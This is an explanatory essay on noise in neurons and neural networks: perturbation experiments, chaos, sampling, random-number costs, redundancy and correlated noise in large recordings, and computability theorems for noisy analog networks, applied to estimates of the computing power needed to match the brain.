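A direct way to study noise in a network is to disturb it slightly and measure the effect. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from inside neurons in the whisker area of living rats. They found that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the cells it contacts. If it contacts a thousand cells or more, fewer than 3% fire an extra spike. A single spike also detectably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network.

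If each extra spike caused as many further spikes as the first, there would be about 22,000 extra spikes after three steps. Inhibition prevents this growth, so the disturbance mainly changes which cells fire and when.

London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes the membrane potential fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. If the signal is spread evenly over a range of 20 millivolts, Shannon's formula then gives only 0.7 to 1.5 bits per reading. They concluded that the cortex must either rely mainly on firing rates or use very large, fast voltage jumps, which were very rare in their recordings. For their network simulations, archived in ModelDB, they modified an earlier model to add spikes and detect the extra ones that followed.

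*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* reports a detailed simulation of 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses of rat cortex. The researchers saved the state of the whole network and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the typical voltage difference between the two runs had passed half its final value. They then made every random outcome identical in both runs and added a single spike to one. The runs separated more slowly but ended up about as far apart. Even a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had the same effect.

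A system in which tiny differences grow like this is chaotic, even if it contains no randomness. In the full simulation, random transmitter release determined how fast the runs separated. Another noise source would have sped up the separation only if it had moved the voltage by more than about 1 millivolt.

These results confirm that copying a brain's exact sequence of spikes is not a sensible goal, because a computer's rounding errors disturb the simulation much as the tiny current does. Extra bits of precision help very little. Differences in a chaotic system grow roughly exponentially, so each additional bit, which halves the initial error, delays the simulation's divergence from the brain only by the time the error takes to double.

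Spike timing may still matter. When the researchers fed spike trains recorded from the thalamus during whisker movements into the same simulated network, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same times on every trial. The thalamus supplied at most 7% of the connections onto neurons in the layers they examined, and most cells needed input from the rest of the network to respond so reliably. The thalamic spikes were identical on every trial, so reliability should be no higher than this in a living animal, where the input varies too.

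Brette objects that using chaos to argue for firing rates confuses chaos with randomness. In a chaotic system, short patterns can recur and the variables remain closely related. Weather is chaotic, for example, and nobody can forecast it a month ahead, but a rapid fall in air pressure often precedes rain.

Suppose neurons A and B always fire within a millisecond of each other, but at a different moment on each trial, and neuron C fires only when both spikes arrive together. A and B seem to fire at random when their spikes are timed from the start of the stimulus. In a model that draws their spikes independently from their average rates, C would almost never fire. To be safe, a simulation has to keep individual spikes and their relative timing, even though its spike sequence will differ from the brain's. Brette's argument removes a reason for believing that firing rates are what matter, but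 it isn't evidence that the cortex relies on coincidences like these.

### Randomness as a resource

Noise can help a neuron detect a weak signal, an effect called stochastic resonance (Masquelier). If a neuron's threshold is 8.5 millivolts, inputs of 7 and 8 millivolts both fail to make it fire, so its output doesn't distinguish them. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt makes the neuron fire on 7% of trials for the weaker input and 31% for the stronger. A hundred such neurons with independent noise would distinguish the inputs easily. With noise of 10 millivolts, the rates are 44% and 48%, and the difference is hard to detect. A computer can compare 7 with 8 directly, so it doesn't need added noise.

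The most ambitious proposal is that the brain uses noise for sampling. The brain has to combine many uncertain judgements, such as a 20% probability that a blurred shape is a dog. It could do this by running through possible interpretations at random, visiting each in proportion to its probability, instead of calculating all the probabilities.

In 2011 Lars Buesing and colleagues proved that a network of randomly firing neurons can sample from a broad class of probability distributions. Each neuron in the model represents a yes-or-no statement and counts as "yes" for a fixed time after a spike, for example 20 milliseconds. Its membrane potential has to equal the logarithm of the odds that its statement is true, given the current states of the other neurons. With time steps of 1 millisecond, a neuron whose statement has a 20% probability of being true fires with a chance of 1 in 81 at each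 step when it is free to fire. It is then "yes" for 20 milliseconds and "no" for 80 on average, so it is "yes" 20% of the time. The pattern across all the neurons at any moment is one sample. Wolfgang Maass, a member of the team, argued more broadly in a 2014 review that noise is a resource.

Sampling avoids calculations that would take exponentially long, but it is slow, and Aimone and Misra count this among its main drawbacks. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Estimating a probability near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 25 independent samples, and to within 1 point takes 2,500. At one independent sample every 20 milliseconds, the first estimate takes half a second and the second takes 50 seconds. Several networks working in parallel would be faster.

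Human behaviour doesn't fit the simplest sampling models. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) compared many models with people's responses and rejected those in which a person averages a few samples or picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. Noisy estimates of prior probabilities, combined with variability in the decision, explained the responses better. A brain that draws many samples quickly could still produce such behaviour.

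*Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* (Ma, Beck and colleagues, 2006) proposes another theory, in which variability is part of how neurons represent uncertainty. If spike counts vary roughly as in a Poisson process, a population with more reliable evidence fires more spikes, and adding the spikes of two populations gives each the right weight. This is like pooling all 1,000 people in the two polls instead of averaging the percentages. *The redemption of noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) describes variability in this theory as a vital part of how the brain computes with probabilities. A computer could store each estimate and its precision as two numbers, then combine them without randomness.

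Randomness can also help with learning. An animal that sometimes varies its behaviour can discover better actions, but a computer needs only a few random draws per action to do the same, rather than one at every synapse. Engineers often randomly switch off some of an artificial network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. They normally use all the units after training, so this noise adds no operations when the finished network runs.

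Laurence Aitchison and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a synapse tracks the uncertainty of its weight. An uncertain synapse should change more when it learns, and its responses may vary more to signal the uncertainty. Synapses from neurons that rarely fire have had less to learn from, so they should be relatively more variable, and the team found this pattern in recordings from mouse visual cortex. But *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* reports similar patterns in a network trained to do its task while saving energy, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that synapses represent uncertainty. If synapses do represent uncertainty, a model needs a second stored number for each one, which doubles the memory for weights and adds arithmetic whenever the synapse learns.

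### The price of random numbers

To reproduce random release at every synapse, a computer needs at least one draw per spike arrival. With 8 bits per draw, it can set the release probability in steps of 1/256. The xorshift generator described earlier produces eight such draws with six simple operations, or 0.75 operations per draw. For synapses with one release site, the totals are:

| | Per second, for 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals |
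|---|---|
| Random bits | 8×10^13 to 8×10^15 |
| Operations to generate them | 7.5×10^12 to 7.5×10^14 |
| All operations, including comparing each draw and adding the result | 3×10^13 to 4×10^15 |

Generating the random bits takes less computation than adding the weights. The full count uses the earlier three to four operations per arrival, so the noise changes the total by less than the tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses. The total also stays within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers plausible for matching the brain's task performance.

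In Buesing's networks, the randomness is in neuron firing instead of transmitter release. One random draw per neuron per millisecond comes to 10^14 draws per second for 10^11 neurons, which is in the middle of the range for synapses. A neuron that fires once per second has a 0.1% chance of firing in each millisecond, which is too small to represent with 8 bits. With 16 bits per draw, the network needs 1.6×10^15 random bits per second.

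These figures assume pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can predict the sequence, but this rarely matters in a simulation. The model only compares each number with a probability and combines the result with thousands of others, so the hidden pattern in a good generator's output is very unlikely to affect the outcome. Aimone and Misra note that the brain-like chips Loihi, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker all use simple pseudo-random generators for their limited randomness.

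The random number generator still has to suit the scale of the model. A 64-bit xorshift sequence repeats after about 1.8×10^19 outputs. If each output supplied eight 8-bit draws, a brain model making 10^14 draws per second would use up the sequence in 17 days. A generator with a 128-bit state avoids this. Processors working in parallel also need different seeds, or synapses in different parts of the model will fail at the same times and their noise won't average out.

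In October 2026 OpenAI proved that L = BPL, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. This means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but a brain simulation needs far more memory than the theorem allows.

A model may not need a random number generator. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, the deterministic network's voltages eventually varied about as much as those of the noisy one. If the brain only needs irregular activity, for example to explore, chaos may provide this without extra operations. Sampling is more demanding because the fluctuations must follow the right probabilities.

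### Changing the noise without changing the average

To test whether random release is useful, an experimenter would have to change the noise while keeping the average signal the same. Under the binomial model, raising the release probability from 0.25 to 0.5 at a synapse with one release site and halving the effect of each packet leaves the average signal unchanged but lowers the coefficient of variation from 1.73 to 1.

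An experimenter who could reduce random noise throughout a circuit in a trained animal could test three explanations of neural variability. If the noise serves no purpose, the animal should perform its task at least as well as before but use more energy. If most of the variability is hidden signal or imperfect inference, the neurons' responses should remain almost as variable. If the brain uses the randomness, the animal should become worse at weighing uncertain evidence or learn more slowly.

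The measurements would have to focus on the first few tens of milliseconds after a stimulus, because chaos later makes activity about equally variable at any level of synaptic noise. Raising the release probability would also use up vesicles faster and so alter short-term plasticity. A simulated network trained on a similar task would avoid that problem, because a programmer can change the noise without changing anything else.

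Beck and colleagues suggest a test that needs no change to the synapses. An experimenter shows an animal two moving stimuli that contain equal information about direction, but one better matches the tuning of the animal's motion-sensitive neurons. The animal's estimates of direction should vary about equally for both stimuli if internal noise causes most of the errors, but less for the better-matched stimulus if imperfect inference does.

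## Averaging over redundant noisy neurons

A single neuron gives an unreliable reading, but if many neurons carry the same signal, averaging them can cancel their errors. A computer with reliable arithmetic doesn't need the copies. If a hundred neurons represent one quantity, a program might store that quantity once, and an estimate that counts every neuron and every spike arrival would be too high. How much to reduce the estimate depends on how well neural noise averages out, and even more on whether the neurons really do carry the same signal.

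### What averaging gains

Suppose *N* neurons each report the same quantity, and each report has an independent random error with variance σ². The variance of their average is σ²/*N*, so the typical error shrinks by a factor of √*N*. Halving the error adds one effective bit, so averaging adds

extra bits = log₂ √*N* = ½ log₂ *N*

A hundred neurons add 3.3 bits to the precision of one, and each further bit takes four times as many neurons.

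Neighbouring neurons tend to fluctuate together, partly because they share inputs. If each pair has a noise correlation *c*, one can picture each neuron's noise as a shared part with variance *c*σ² and a private part with variance (1 − *c*)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the private part by *N* and leaves the shared part as it was:

variance of the average = σ² [*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*]

A smaller number of independent neurons would give the same variance:

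effective number of neurons = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

With 100 neurons and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 0.109σ². Averaging them reduces noise as much as averaging about 9 independent neurons, which adds 1.6 bits of precision over a single neuron. More neurons hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*c*, or 10.

| Neurons | Extra bits, *c* = 0 | Extra bits, *c* = 0.01 | Extra bits, *c* = 0.1 |
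|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A group of neurons therefore needs only slightly more bits than one neuron. If noise is 10% of a neuron's range, the neuron has 1.5 effective bits by the rounding-error formula. A hundred such neurons together have between 3 and 5 effective bits, so one 8-bit number could replace all of them.

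### Meister's argument

Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, thinks the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one neuron can't do so robustly (interview with Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, 2019). Silicon isn't noisy in the way neurons are, so he expects human-level AI to use methods that suit silicon better and to need less computation than scaling up from the retina would suggest.

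Carlsmith lists averaging over redundant neurons among the reasons his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s may be too high. He says summarising groups of neurons could make the budget "possibly much smaller", but doesn't calculate a figure. He would have investigated this question next given more time.

Theoretical work gives Meister's premise some support. In *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, Doi and Lewicki (2014) worked out how much redundancy lets a population of noisy neurons best encode a distorted, noisy input with limited resources. In their model, some redundancy is worth the resources it uses because it protects the signal from noise.

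Meister also points to how little information people produce. Typing, speaking and playing the piano all convey between 10 and 40 bits per second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) put human throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion, and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons for so slow an output. This is weak evidence for a discount, because a slow output can require a lot of computation. A chess move conveys about five bits, however long the player thinks. Meister acknowledges that some tasks, such as finding the prime factors of a number, require heavy computation to produce few bits, but he sees no evidence that human tasks are like this.

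### Correlations that averaging can't remove

A single neuron can often detect a subtle change in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer can, although an observer whose brain averaged over many such neurons should do much better. *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* (Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome, 1994) explains that correlated noise may keep the benefit of averaging small. Early measurements in neighbouring cortical neurons typically found correlations of around 0.1, and at that level 50 neurons provide 85% of what an unlimited number could. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002) describe the same limit on a finer timescale. A spike in one neuron often makes a spike in its neighbour slightly more likely within a few milliseconds, and averaging does not remove this shared variability.

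However, the average correlation is a poor guide to the damage. For example, suppose two neurons' spike counts each have a standard deviation of 5 and a noise correlation of 0.5. If a change in the stimulus adds ten spikes to both, the brain should add their counts. The sum rises by 20, with a standard deviation of 8.7. If the change adds ten spikes to one neuron and removes ten from the other, the brain should subtract. The difference also changes by 20, but its standard deviation is only 5 because the shared noise partly cancels. With independent noise, the standard deviation would be 7.1 in both cases, so the same correlation makes the first change harder to detect and the second easier. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) therefore stress the fine structure of the correlations in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*.

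In 2014 Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed that correlated noise limits the information in very large neural populations only if it shifts the whole population's responses in the same direction as a real change in the stimulus would. For example, suppose noise in the retina makes a grating (a pattern of stripes) tilted at 45 degrees produce the signals of one tilted at 46 degrees. Every neuron in the visual cortex then responds as it would to a 46-degree grating, so no way of combining the responses can reveal the error.

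This component is usually far smaller than the other correlations, which makes it hard to measure directly. But it leaves a trace in the way information grows with the number of neurons:

1/*I*ₙ = 1/(*aN*) + 1/*I*∞

*I*ₙ is the information in *N* neurons, measured as the inverse variance of the best estimate from a weighted sum of their responses. Each neuron initially contributes *a*, and the total cannot exceed *I*∞. The earlier formula for equal neurons has the same form, with a ceiling of 1/*c*, where *c* is the correlation. Reaching 95% of the ceiling takes 19 × *I*∞/*a* neurons, which is 171 for equal neurons with a correlation of 0.1.

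### Recordings from hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, measured how information grows with the number of neurons recorded in the primary visual cortex of mice. They recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at once while the mice watched gratings drift in eight directions. Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes the correlations between neurons but keeps each neuron's own responses, information grew linearly.

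The fitted curve implies that it takes tens of thousands of neurons to hold 95% of the available information about direction. If the number is 40,000, the ceiling is the information that about 2,100 independent neurons would hold, which gives 5.5 more bits of precision than one neuron. Equally informative neurons would have the same ceiling if every pair had a correlation of only 0.0005, so most of the correlation that experimenters measure between pairs must have no effect on the ceiling. The estimate extrapolates to populations about a hundred times larger than those recorded, and any measurement noise inflates the number of neurons that seem to be required.

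Researchers using a microscope with 16 laser beams reported in 2020 that correlated noise already limited the signal in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The strongest pattern of shared noise in their recordings was perpendicular to the visual signal, so it did not degrade it. The patterns that limited the signal were about ten times smaller, and the resulting precision agreed with the sharpness of a mouse's vision.

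The recordings of up to 50,000 neurons that Stringer describes reached a far higher precision. A suitably weighted sum of the responses distinguished 45 from 46 degrees on 95% of test trials. The threshold mentioned earlier, about a third of a degree, divides the 180 degrees of possible orientations into some 500 distinguishable steps, or 9 bits. Marius Pachitariu, a member of the team, says in Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* that more neurons and more stimuli reveal finer differences. Information in these recordings also seemed to level off, but at larger populations than Kafashan's team estimated. Kafashan's team suggests this is because the slower imaging added measurement noise.

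In *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026) reanalyze Stringer's data and dispute that there is a ceiling. They examined 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. They measured the strength of each pattern of shared noise and its overlap with the signal, then worked out how both change as the population grows. The strongest patterns overlap with the signal, but too little to stop the information from growing. In one mouse it grows roughly as *N*^0.52, so doubling the number of neurons adds about a quarter of a bit, compared with half a bit for independent neurons.

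The claim of unlimited growth is also an extrapolation, since it assumes that the fitted laws hold for populations nobody has recorded. Moosavi and colleagues note that the retina supplies limited information and the visual cortex has a limited number of neurons, so growth in a real mouse reaches some limit whether or not those laws hold.

The dispute affects how many neurons a model could leave out without losing precision. It barely affects how many bits the number replacing them would need, because averaging even 50,000 independent neurons adds only 7.8 bits. How much a brain estimate can be reduced depends much more on whether those neurons encode one quantity or thousands.

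### How many quantities a population carries

The activity of 5,000 neurons at any moment can be described by 5,000 numbers, or as a point in a 5,000-dimensional space. If every neuron carried a copy of the same signal, the point would move along a line. If each neuron carried a different mixture of the same ten signals, the point would stay within a ten-dimensional subspace, and ten numbers would be enough to work out every neuron's activity.

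Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, according to which the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons lies in a subspace of about ten dimensions. Taken at face value, this would greatly reduce the operation count. Updating 5,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons every millisecond takes 2.5×10^7 FLOP/s. Updating ten variables that influence one another linearly would take 100 MACs per millisecond, or 2×10^5 FLOP/s, which is 125 times less. Nonlinear interactions would take more operations.

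The number of dimensions also depends on what the animal is doing. A monkey that only reaches from one point to another may use few dimensions because the task has few. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, activity in the motor cortex has more dimensions when experimenters sample a broad set of movements, and in large mouse recordings, all or nearly all of the neurons are needed to fully capture the responses to stimuli. Jason Manley and colleagues, who recorded up to a million mouse neurons at once, reported in 2024 that the number of reliable dimensions kept growing as they recorded more neurons.

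A count of dimensions usually leaves out the weaker patterns of activity, but a model that kept only the strongest patterns would lose much of what the neurons encode. In the power law that Moosavi and colleagues fitted to one mouse, the ten strongest noise patterns would make up only about 40% of the noise in a very large population. Kafashan and colleagues found that 38% of the dimensions held 90% of the noise variance in their recordings but only 59% of the information about direction. Recovering 90% of the information took 87% of the dimensions. The weak patterns can be informative despite containing little signal because they also contain little noise.

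Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "dimension", which the *Transmitter* essay distinguishes. A curved sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but two coordinates specify any point on it. Similarly, a neural population's activity can depend on a few underlying variables (its intrinsic dimensions) but curve through many more dimensions (its embedding dimensions). If there are few intrinsic dimensions, a computer can store the population's state compactly, but it may still have to calculate how the activity curves through the embedding dimensions.

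### Neurons that serve several variables

In mixed coding, one neuron responds to several variables. Suppose 100 neurons each respond to a different weighted sum of ten variables. A program could store the ten variables instead, which reduces the count tenfold. Someone who tested only one variable would find that all 100 neurons carry information about it, and might wrongly conclude that a hundredfold reduction is possible.

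Kafashan and colleagues found a mild version of this with a single variable. About 30% of the recorded neurons carried 90% of the information distinguishing one pair of directions, but only about 55% for the neighbouring pair. No fixed subset did clearly better than a random one across all directions, so neurons that look redundant in one comparison are useful in another.

Neurons can also respond nonlinearly to combinations of inputs. Suppose a receiving neuron should fire when exactly one of two statements is true. It can't do this by adding two weighted inputs, one for each statement, because any weights that make it fire for either statement alone also make it fire for both. It can if it also gives a negative weight to a third input that is active only when both statements are true. The third input adds no information to the other two, so it would seem redundant in a count of variables,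 but it performs part of the computation. A program that stored only the two statements would have to compute the combination again.

Groups of grid cells, which help animals keep track of their location, can look redundant when they aren't. Each cell fires at regular intervals across the ground, and the intervals differ between groups. A group that repeats every 30 centimetres doesn't indicate which repetition the animal is in. Along a line, three groups with intervals of 30, 40 and 50 centimetres produce a combined pattern that repeats only every 6 metres. Without the third group, the pattern repeats every 1.2 metres. All three groups encode position, but each contributes different information, like the digits of a number, rather than duplicating the others.

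### Networks that correct their errors

Averaging assumes that each neuron's errors are independent of the others'. In spiking networks like those Boerlin and Denève described, neurons correct one another. Each neuron's membrane potential tracks the difference between the intended signal and the signal the population's spikes have conveyed so far. A neuron fires only when its spike would reduce that difference, and the spike immediately inhibits the others so that they don't make the same correction. Theorists call such a network balanced because excitation and inhibition nearly cancel in each cell.

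Suppose a population represents the value 0.3 by having 30% of its neurons fire in a short interval. If 100 neurons fire independently, the count has a standard deviation of 4.6, so the typical error is 0.046. If they coordinate perfectly, the count is between 29 and 31, so the error is at most 0.01. With 10,000 neurons, the independent error falls to 0.0046 and the coordinated error to 0.0001. Coordination makes the error shrink as 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*, so the group gains up to log₂ *N* bits, twice as many as from averaging independent neurons.

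The formula for correlated noise shows how experimenters could miss such a network. If exactly 30 of 100 interchangeable neurons fire each time, each pair has a noise correlation of −1/99, or about −0.01. An experimenter recording pairs could easily mistake this correlation for zero, even though it cancels all the noise in the total.

Nobody knows how much of the cortex works this way. The scheme needs fast, accurate inhibition, but transmission delays let several neurons make the same correction before the first one can inhibit the others. Release failures also add independent noise at each synapse, and the resulting error shrinks only as 1/√*N*.

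A digital model can still represent a balanced group of 100 neurons as one number, with about 7 extra bits instead of 3.3. But a programmer can't partly simplify the group by deleting half of its neurons without readjusting the rest, because that would destroy the coordination and much of the precision.

### How large the discount could be

Replacing a group of neurons with one number makes sense only when the estimate is for matching task performance, because a model of each cell's input-output behaviour must represent the cells separately. Even then, the neurons must carry the same quantity in everything the brain does, not just in one experiment. They must also send it to the same places, and the cells that receive it must respond only to the group's total.

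Even then, the saving in operations is smaller than the number of neurons suggests, because event-driven counting already charges little for neurons that rarely fire. Take two groups of 100 neurons in which each sender contacts 10% of the receivers, for a total of 1,000 synapses. A program that replaces each group with one number needs a single connection between them, but that number changes gradually, so the program must multiply and add at regular intervals:

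| Average firing rate | FLOP/s at one per spike arrival | One connection, updated every 10 ms | One connection, updated every 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 Hz | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 10 Hz | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

At one spike per second, grouping reduces the synaptic arithmetic fivefold if the signal changes slowly, but doubles the arithmetic if the program needs 1-millisecond steps. Grouping would reduce the arithmetic at least 500-fold compared with a clock-driven simulation that updates all 1,000 synapses every millisecond, but event-driven counting alone achieves much of that reduction.

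Simulating a whole brain with 10^11 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 10^14 spike arrivals per second takes about 6×10^14 FLOP/s with a 1-millisecond step. If the entire brain consisted of such groups of 100, firing once per second and exchanging slow signals, the neurons would need 5×10^12 FLOP/s and the connections 2×10^13, reducing the total by a factor of 24. But if each of 10^14 synapses joined a different pair of groups, the connections alone would need 2×10^16 FLOP/s, much more than the estimate without grouping.

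The recordings support a smaller discount. Kafashan and colleagues conservatively estimated that 48,000 neurons would be enough to judge a grating's direction better than a mouse probably can. The part of the visual cortex that responds to the grating contains one to ten times that many neurons. For this one variable, a model could therefore leave out between none and nine tenths of them, though some of those may be essential for other variables. This makes tenfold a reasonable upper figure for the discount on an estimate built from neurons and spikes, if the estimate doesn't already treat groups of neurons as single units. A hundredfold discount would require neural activity to be low-dimensional across everything the brain can do, and the largest recordings are evidence against that.

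## What noise does to the computing power of analog networks

Every estimate in operations per second assumes that a finite number of operations can match what the brain does. This assumption would fail if the brain used the exact values of continuous quantities such as membrane potentials, because writing down an exact value would take infinitely many digits and a computer stores only a few. Mathematicians have studied idealised networks with continuous values and found that their computing power depends heavily on whether the values contain noise.

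### Four classes of yes-or-no questions

Theorists often rank machines by the questions they can answer about strings of symbols. The machine reads a string of 0s and 1s one symbol at a time, then outputs yes or no. The strings that should get a yes form a "language", and a machine recognises the language if it answers correctly for strings of every length. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. A Turing machine also has an unlimited tape that it can read and write, which lets it run any computer program.

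| Class of language | Example | What a machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Definite | Strings that end with 0 | The last few symbols |
| Regular | Strings with an even number of 1s | A fixed amount of memory that never fades |
| Decidable | Some 0s followed by equally many 1s | Memory that grows with the string |
| Undecidable | Strings of *n* 1s for which the *n*th computer program eventually stops | Answers that no program can work out |

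Each of the first three classes includes the one above it. The strings that *begin* with 0 form a regular language that isn't definite, because the machine has to remember the first symbol no matter how many others follow.

### Unlimited memory in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, analysed networks with rational weights in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and limits the result to between 0 and 1. They proved that a network of about 1,000 such units can compute anything a Turing machine can, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the machine's own. Because the number of units is fixed, the network has to store its unlimited memory in the digits of the units' activity values.

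It does this with stacks, which are lists that a program can read and change only at the top. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape. A number *q* holds one stack, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for each stored 0 and the digit 3 for each stored 1:

add a 0: *q* becomes *q*/4 + 1/4

add a 1: *q* becomes *q*/4 + 3/4

remove the top symbol: *q* becomes 4*q* − 1 if it was a 0, or 4*q* − 3 if it was a 1

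A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. Adding a 0 on top changes the value to about 0.453. The value is always below 1/2 when the top symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1, so a unit can read the top symbol without distinguishing two nearly equal numbers.

Deeper symbols are more sensitive to error, because removing a symbol multiplies any error in *q* by four. Suppose *q* is off by 0.01, which is 1% of its range and about the best that Koch expected of any variable in a neuron. The error grows to 0.04 after one removal and 0.16 after two. The gap between 1/2 and 3/4 allows errors of up to 0.125, so only the top two symbols can be read reliably. Each further symbol requires two more bits of precision.

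### Weights that contain the answers

With arbitrary real numbers as weights, the networks are more powerful than any Turing machine. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved that they can recognise every language in exponential time, even with only one irrational weight. Exponential time means that the running time can multiply with each symbol added to the input.

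For example, the *n*th digit of a weight could be 1 if the *n*th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out all these digits, but the network can look up any of them by shifting the number *n* places and reading a digit. The 1994 proof uses a more general version of this method, in which the weight lists a logic circuit for every length of input.

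Looking up an answer takes time, and a table for an arbitrary language needs exponentially many digits because there are 2^*n* strings of length *n*. If the running time can grow no faster than a power of the input's length (polynomial time), the networks recognise a smaller class of languages called P/poly. These are the languages that a Turing machine can recognise in polynomial time with "advice", a reasonably short text that depends only on the input's length. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) treats the real weights as the advice, so the extra power comes entirely from information already in the weights. Even with this help, Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely that the networks could solve NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing problems, in polynomial time.

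Analog networks with random units can still compute more than Turing machines if the units' probabilities are exact real numbers, a case covered in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*. An exact probability can store information, just as a weight can. But the network has to estimate the probability from many random samples, and each additional bit takes about four times as many, so it can extract only a few bits in polynomial time.

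Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that a computer needs only a number of bits proportional to *T* to reproduce a network's output over *T* steps. If each step enlarges errors at most tenfold, about 3.3 bits per step are enough, which comes to 3,300 bits for 1,000 steps. So even a noise-free analog network needs only finitely many digits for a computation of finite length. Real neural variables carry only a few effective bits, so most of those 3,300 bits would describe noise.

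### A fixed amount of noise

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, added a random disturbance to the network's state after every step and required the output to be right only with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. With almost any realistic kind of noise, however weak, the network can then recognise only regular languages, even with unlimited time and exact real weights. A finite automaton could therefore replace it. The theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons and hybrids of analog and digital parts.

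*On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) gives a short version of the reasoning. After reading a string, a noisy network has a probability distribution over its possible states. Further input can't make two such distributions easier to tell apart. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution, the network must therefore respond to both in the same way from then on. Noise blurs the distributions so much that only a finite number are clearly different, and each of these can serve as one state of a finite automaton.

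This is consistent with the fact that analog machines can match Turing machines, because the two results make different assumptions about noise. An analog machine needs finer precision to store a longer stack, so it matches a Turing machine only if its noise can be as small as each computation requires. Maass and Orponen instead fix the noise in advance. Every real computer also has limited memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton too.

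Noise that always stays small enough doesn't reduce the computing power of analog networks any further. Suppose a unit stores 0 or 1 to record whether the number of 1s so far is even, and noise moves it by at most 0.1 per step. If the network resets the unit to the nearer of the two values at every step, errors never accumulate. Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language, some network recognises it with perfect reliability if the noise stays below a small enough limit.

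How far noise moves a value is a poor measure of the harm it does. In an example from the same paper, noise that turns every value *x* into something very close to −*x* moves values far but preserves most of the information. Noise that moves *x* to a random place in a wider neighbourhood can do more harm while moving values much less.

### How noise erases the past

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so very large disturbances, though extremely rare, can happen at any step. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network under such noise can recognise only definite languages. For example, it can detect whether a string ends with 0, but it cannot reliably detect whether a long enough string began with 0.

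The simplest example of the effect is a leaky variable that starts at 1 if the first symbol is 0, and at 0 otherwise. At each step it keeps 90% of its value and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An observer who guesses the first symbol from the variable is right 94% of the time after 5 steps, 79% after 10, 61% after 20, and barely more than half the time after 50.

Here the leak does much of the damage, and a better design avoids it. Consider a memory cell with two stable values, +1 and −1, which returns to the nearer one after each step. It loses its content only when a single disturbance is large enough to carry it past zero. With steps of 1 millisecond, the cell's reliability depends enormously on the noise:

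| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of a flip per step | Time until the cell is right only 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4×10^−4 | 0.26 seconds |
| 0.2 | 3×10^−7 | 6.5 minutes |
| 0.1 | 8×10^−24 | about 460 billion years |

The proof applies to every possible network design. Because Gaussian noise can carry the network from any state to any region of its range, each step has at least a small probability *c* of erasing the network's memory, meaning that the next state no longer depends on the current one. The chance that any memory remains after *r* steps is therefore at most (1 − *c*)^*r*. To be right 90% of the time about both kinds of string, the network must accept one kind with a probability at least 0.8 higher than the other. That becomes impossible once (1 − *c*)^*r* falls below 0.8, which takes 23 steps if *c* is 0.01 and about seven years of 1-millisecond steps if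 *c* is 10^−12.

Ion channels open and close at random, so a brain probably has some tiny chance of jumping between very different states. The Gaussian result is therefore probably the more realistic one. But the theorem limits memory only over unlimited time, and *c* could be so small that the limit has no effect within a human lifetime.

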